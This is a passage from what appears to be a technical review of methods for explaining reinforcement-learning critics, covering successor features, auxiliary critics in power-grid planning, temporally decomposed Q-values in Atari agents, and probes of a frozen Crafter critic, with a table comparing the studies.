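| Right | 2.12 | 0.27 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Top | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.56 | −0.25 |

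With the left camera, the reconstructed value is typically wrong by eight times the difference between the best policy and the worst. Yet it ranks the policies better than the direct value does. Both can be true because adding the same large amount to every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged. (The direct values aren't good either. If the returns were evenly spread, guessing the midpoint for every policy would give an error of 0.25.)

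Scarpellini and colleagues point out that the reward is not a weighted sum of their features, so part of the error comes from reward that the features leave out. Another part may come from badly fitted successor features, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. A decent ranking is enough for choosing a robot policy, but a list of contributions that adds up to 80 would be useless for explaining a critic's output of 10, even if the totals ranked every state correctly.

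*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) studies policies that must serve new goals after training has ended. One of its comparisons uses fitted successor features to control an agent. It trains a successor-feature network on recorded data, taking each next action from the frozen policy. Given a new goal, expressed as weights w on the features, the method scores a small set of candidate actions by ψ·w and takes the best. It beat the frozen policy in two of 12 test settings, tied in four and did worse in six.

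This is a demanding test of ψ, because choosing the highest score favours actions whose scores are overestimated, and about half of the candidates were random actions. But it measures how much reward the predictions help to earn. The score does not use the frozen policy's critic, so the six losses could occur even if ψ·w matched that critic closely.

### Additional critics that use the agent's own values

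Tsuchiya and colleagues' method uses a different training target from all of these. Its additional critics, such as one for accidents in each area of a power grid, learn to predict the reward plus the discounted value that the original critic assigns to the next state.

Each additional critic bootstraps from the original critic's value for the next state. The critic for area 1 is trained only on accidents in area 1, so if it bootstrapped from itself, as critics usually do, its values would be computed as if every later accident happened there too. The original critic was trained on the usual mix of accidents, so using its value limits the assumption that accidents happen in area 1 to the next transition.

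This choice also ties the additional critics closely to the original one. Let p_k be the chance that the next transition is of kind k, and let q_k(s, a) be what the additional critic for that kind has learned. If each has settled on the average of its targets, then

the sum over k of p_k × q_k(s, a) = average of r + γQ(s′, a′) = Q(s, a) − δ(s, a)

where δ is the Bellman residual. So the weighted average misses the critic's output by the residual at one state-action pair. A full map fitted after training misses it by the residuals at every state the agent goes on to visit.

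This matters for the critic from the last section, whose values for A, B and C are 10.8, 12 and 10. A full map gives A a value of 8.1. An additional critic for the step from A to B has the target 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is exactly the original critic's value for A. But it explains the 10.8 only as "the next state is B, and B is worth 12". It doesn't explain why B is worth 12 or include anything about C.

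One could look further ahead before turning to the critic. Adding up the real rewards for N steps and then using the critic's value gives, on average,

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^{N−1}r_{N−1} + γ^N Q_N = Q₀ − (δ₀ + γδ₁ + … + γ^{N−1}δ_{N−1})

Here Q_N is the critic's value N steps later and δ_t is the residual at step t. Tsuchiya and colleagues' method has N = 1, and a full map never uses the critic. For A, one step gives 10.8 and two steps give 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Each additional step adds another residual, so a longer explanation of an inconsistent critic generally agrees with it less well. Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest applying their method repeatedly to cover more steps, and note that this would take more computation. With four kinds of accident, there are already 64 possible sequences over three steps.

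Their experiment places power-supply vehicles in three areas before accidents happen. Of the accidents, 20 per cent hit area 1, 30 per cent area 2, 10 per cent area 3 and 40 per cent all three areas. Accidents confined to area 1 do the most damage, up to 200 megawatts, and each vehicle covers 10 megawatts. An episode has three steps. The agent preferred to place 15 vehicles in each area, and Tsuchiya and colleagues compared this with two alternatives that a user might suggest:

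| Vehicles in areas 1, 2 and 3 | Original critic | Average of the four additional critics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 15 | 1.3614 | 1.4098 | 0.0484 |
| 20, 15, 10 | 1.3610 | 1.3890 | 0.0280 |
| 20, 10, 15 | 1.2453 | 1.3562 | 0.1109 |

The additional critics rank the three options in the same order as the original critic, and the two values for the agent's own choice differ by only about 3.5 per cent. The individual values also make sense. Fifteen vehicles can't cover the worse accidents in area 1, so the critic for those accidents has the lowest of the four values for the agent's choice. Moving vehicles to area 1 raises that value and lowers the values for accidents elsewhere.

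The differences between options match less well. The first option's value exceeds the second's by 0.0004 under the original critic and by 0.0208 under the additional critics, 52 times as much. The gap between the first and third options is 0.1161 under the original critic and 0.0536 under the additional critics, less than half as large. An explanation of why the agent rejected an alternative depends on these differences. Every mismatch in the table is far larger than 0.0004, so the matching order of the top two options could be due to chance.

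Several things could have caused the mismatches. The original critic probably has residuals of its own. The average must also weight each critic by the chance of its accident, and Tsuchiya and colleagues mention an average but don't give the weights. Finally, they say that the additional critics can learn during or after the agent's training, but in this experiment all the critics learned together for 1,500 episodes, so the original critic kept changing while the additional ones learned. Freezing the original critic first would remove that cause. They leave efficient training of the additional critics after the agent's training to future work.

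Training took 107.1 seconds with the four additional critics and 19.5 without them, so each one takes about as long to train as the agent. The experiment is rough, but it is the only one here that fits a decomposition to a critic and reports the two values side by side, which it does for three actions in one situation. Tsuchiya and colleagues also plot the agent's preferred placement after 500, 1,000 and 1,500 episodes, and see no substantial difference between the original critic and the average at any of the three.

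### Retraining Atari agents to predict separate rewards

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, worked with larger critics, deep Q-networks that play Atari video games from images. They replaced the single Q-value for each action with a list of numbers that add up to it. In the version they used for their explanations, the list contains the expected discounted reward at each of the next 40 steps, followed by one number for all later rewards.

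In one example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest or down past a row of coins. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are similar, at 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The discounted rewards at each step, which add up to these Q-values, are quite different. Going up gives four zeros followed by 3.26, while going down gives one zero followed by 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81.

The first attempt at training summed the list and applied the ordinary Q-learning loss to the total. The list did not converge to the separate rewards, as expected, because a scalar loss constrains only the sum of the components. The loss that worked compares the lists entry by entry. The target for the first entry is the reward just received, and the target for each later entry is the preceding entry in the next state's list. The last entry collects all rewards beyond the horizon.

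Towers and colleagues retrained publicly available agents in two stages. Each retrained agent first learned for 1 million steps from the original agent's stored experience, then for 4 million steps from playing the game. An additional loss pulled its choices towards the original agent's. In one set of runs, the retrained agents predicted 25 separate rewards and scored 399.0 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pacman, compared with 386.9, 1,324 and 2,433 for the original agents. Predicting rewards separately therefore doesn't seem to hurt performance, and varying the number of predicted rewards made little difference.

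Towers and colleagues check whether the new agents value situations as the old ones did by plotting the mean squared difference between the old and new agents' Q-values during training, averaged over the three games and three repeats. They say the new values get close to the old ones, but give no figure for the gap in the text. They add that having one reward in each entry, instead of several, was an important factor.

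The new agent chooses its actions by adding up the lists, so they agree with its Q-values by construction and take part in its decisions, much like the predictions in the embedded self-prediction model. Their accuracy is less certain. In one Space Invaders position, the agent predicts a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits the rate at which it can shoot. Towers and colleagues offer this kind of plausibility as support, but they don't measure how closely the predicted rewards match the ones the agent receives.

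The lists are much weaker as explanations of the old agent. Two lists can have the same total but different entries, so even identical Q-values wouldn't show that the old agent's value came from the rewards in the new agent's list. The new agents also scored 3, 9 and 13 per cent higher than the old ones. Some of that increase may be chance, since there was only one training run per game, but 4 million further steps of play could easily have changed the agent's value estimates. If the old critic had been returning 10.8 for a state worth 8.1, retraining would tend to correct the error, and the new list would then explain 8.1 rather than 10.8.

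The loss that penalizes differences between the two agents does not prevent this. It compares their preferences between actions, which depend only on how the Q-values for different actions compare. If the old critic's Q-values were 5 too high for every action, a new agent without that error would have the same preferences and incur no penalty.

A stricter version of the experiment would leave the old network unchanged and train a separate list beside it, with the old network choosing the next action at each step. The difference between the list's total and the old network's Q-value would measure how much of the value the list accounts for. Towers and colleagues suggest that the simple relationship between lists and Q-values might allow more efficient training of existing agents, but they don't pursue it.

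### Reading a frozen critic directly

One can also test a critic without fitting anything to it. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) edit part of a situation, keep the rest fixed, and record how the critic's output changes. Their agent plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft in which it gathers materials, makes tools and eventually mines a diamond. They trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation and froze the critic after 10 billion steps.

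A diamond is useless without an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues therefore tested four versions of each situation, with and without a diamond in view and with and without the pickaxe, and predicted that the version with both would have the highest value. They excluded situations in which the agent could have made the pickaxe on the spot. The critic's values matched the prediction in 95.61 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. In a similar test with iron and a stone pickaxe, they matched in 87.67 per cent of cases. In a test comparing ripe and unripe plants, they matched in 99.31 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

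These tests of the critic are strong evidence that its output depends on combinations of things, not just on whether a diamond is visible. But a lookup table with the right value for every situation would pass them too, so they don't establish Naderi and colleagues' conclusion that the critic has formed a model of the game's world. The tests also compare only the order of the values, so they can't show how much the diamond contributes to a value.

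A fitted list could help explain why the agent trained by Naderi and colleagues ended 69 per cent of 10,000 episodes by walking into lava. The critic's value was negative in 71.84 per cent of the situations just before it did so, and in nearly all of these situations the agent was low on food, water or energy. The reward function deducted 0.1 for each point of health lost, but nothing for dying in lava. Naderi and colleagues infer that the agent was avoiding the health losses to come. That seems likely, and the behaviour stopped when they added a penalty of 2 for dying, but we can't tell from a single negative value which expected rewards and penalties it combines.

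Crafter would suit such a list well. Each of the game's 22 achievements gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent unlocks it, and the only other reward is plus or minus 0.1 for each point of health gained or lost, so 23 features would reproduce every reward exactly. One could fit successor features to the frozen critic's policy and compare ψ·w with the critic's output. Repeating Naderi and colleagues' edits would then show whether both change by the same amount when a pickaxe appears.

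The closest experiment to this so far recovers transitions rather than visits. Letcher and colleagues, whose method finds transitions that fit a frozen critic, applied it to an agent controlling a simulated arm, then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. The original agent had learned only to reach positions, but the new policies were close to optimal for goals that involved the arm's velocity. The critic's values therefore contained a good deal of usable information about the arm. This test again judges the recovered model against the actual environment.

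As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that fits successor features or a map of future states to a large frozen critic and reports how far the reconstructed values are from the critic's own. The existing studies differ in what they hold fixed and what they use as a yardstick:

| Study | Held fixed | Bootstraps from | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* | Policy | Its own estimates for shorter horizons | Exact chances of events in the environment |
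| Patel and colleagues | Policy | Nothing; learns from complete simulated futures | Simulated futures on unused traces |
| Kim and colleagues | Policy | Nothing; runs a simulator | Correct choice of tools and working code; explanations only by reading |
| Scarpellini and colleagues | Policy and recorded data | Its own estimates for the next state | Returns and rankings of policies |
| *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* | Policy and recorded data | Its own estimates for the next state | Reward earned when the predictions choose the actions |
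| Tsuchiya and colleagues | Nothing in the experiment, though the method allows a frozen critic | The original critic's value for the next state | The original critic's output |
| Towers and colleagues | Nothing in the new agent; the old agent serves as a teacher | The new agent's own lists | The old agent's scores and Q-values |
| Letcher and colleagues | Critic and policies | The critic's values | Real transitions and the performance of new policies |
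| Naderi and colleagues | Critic | Nothing; fits no decomposition | Orderings predicted from the rules of the game |
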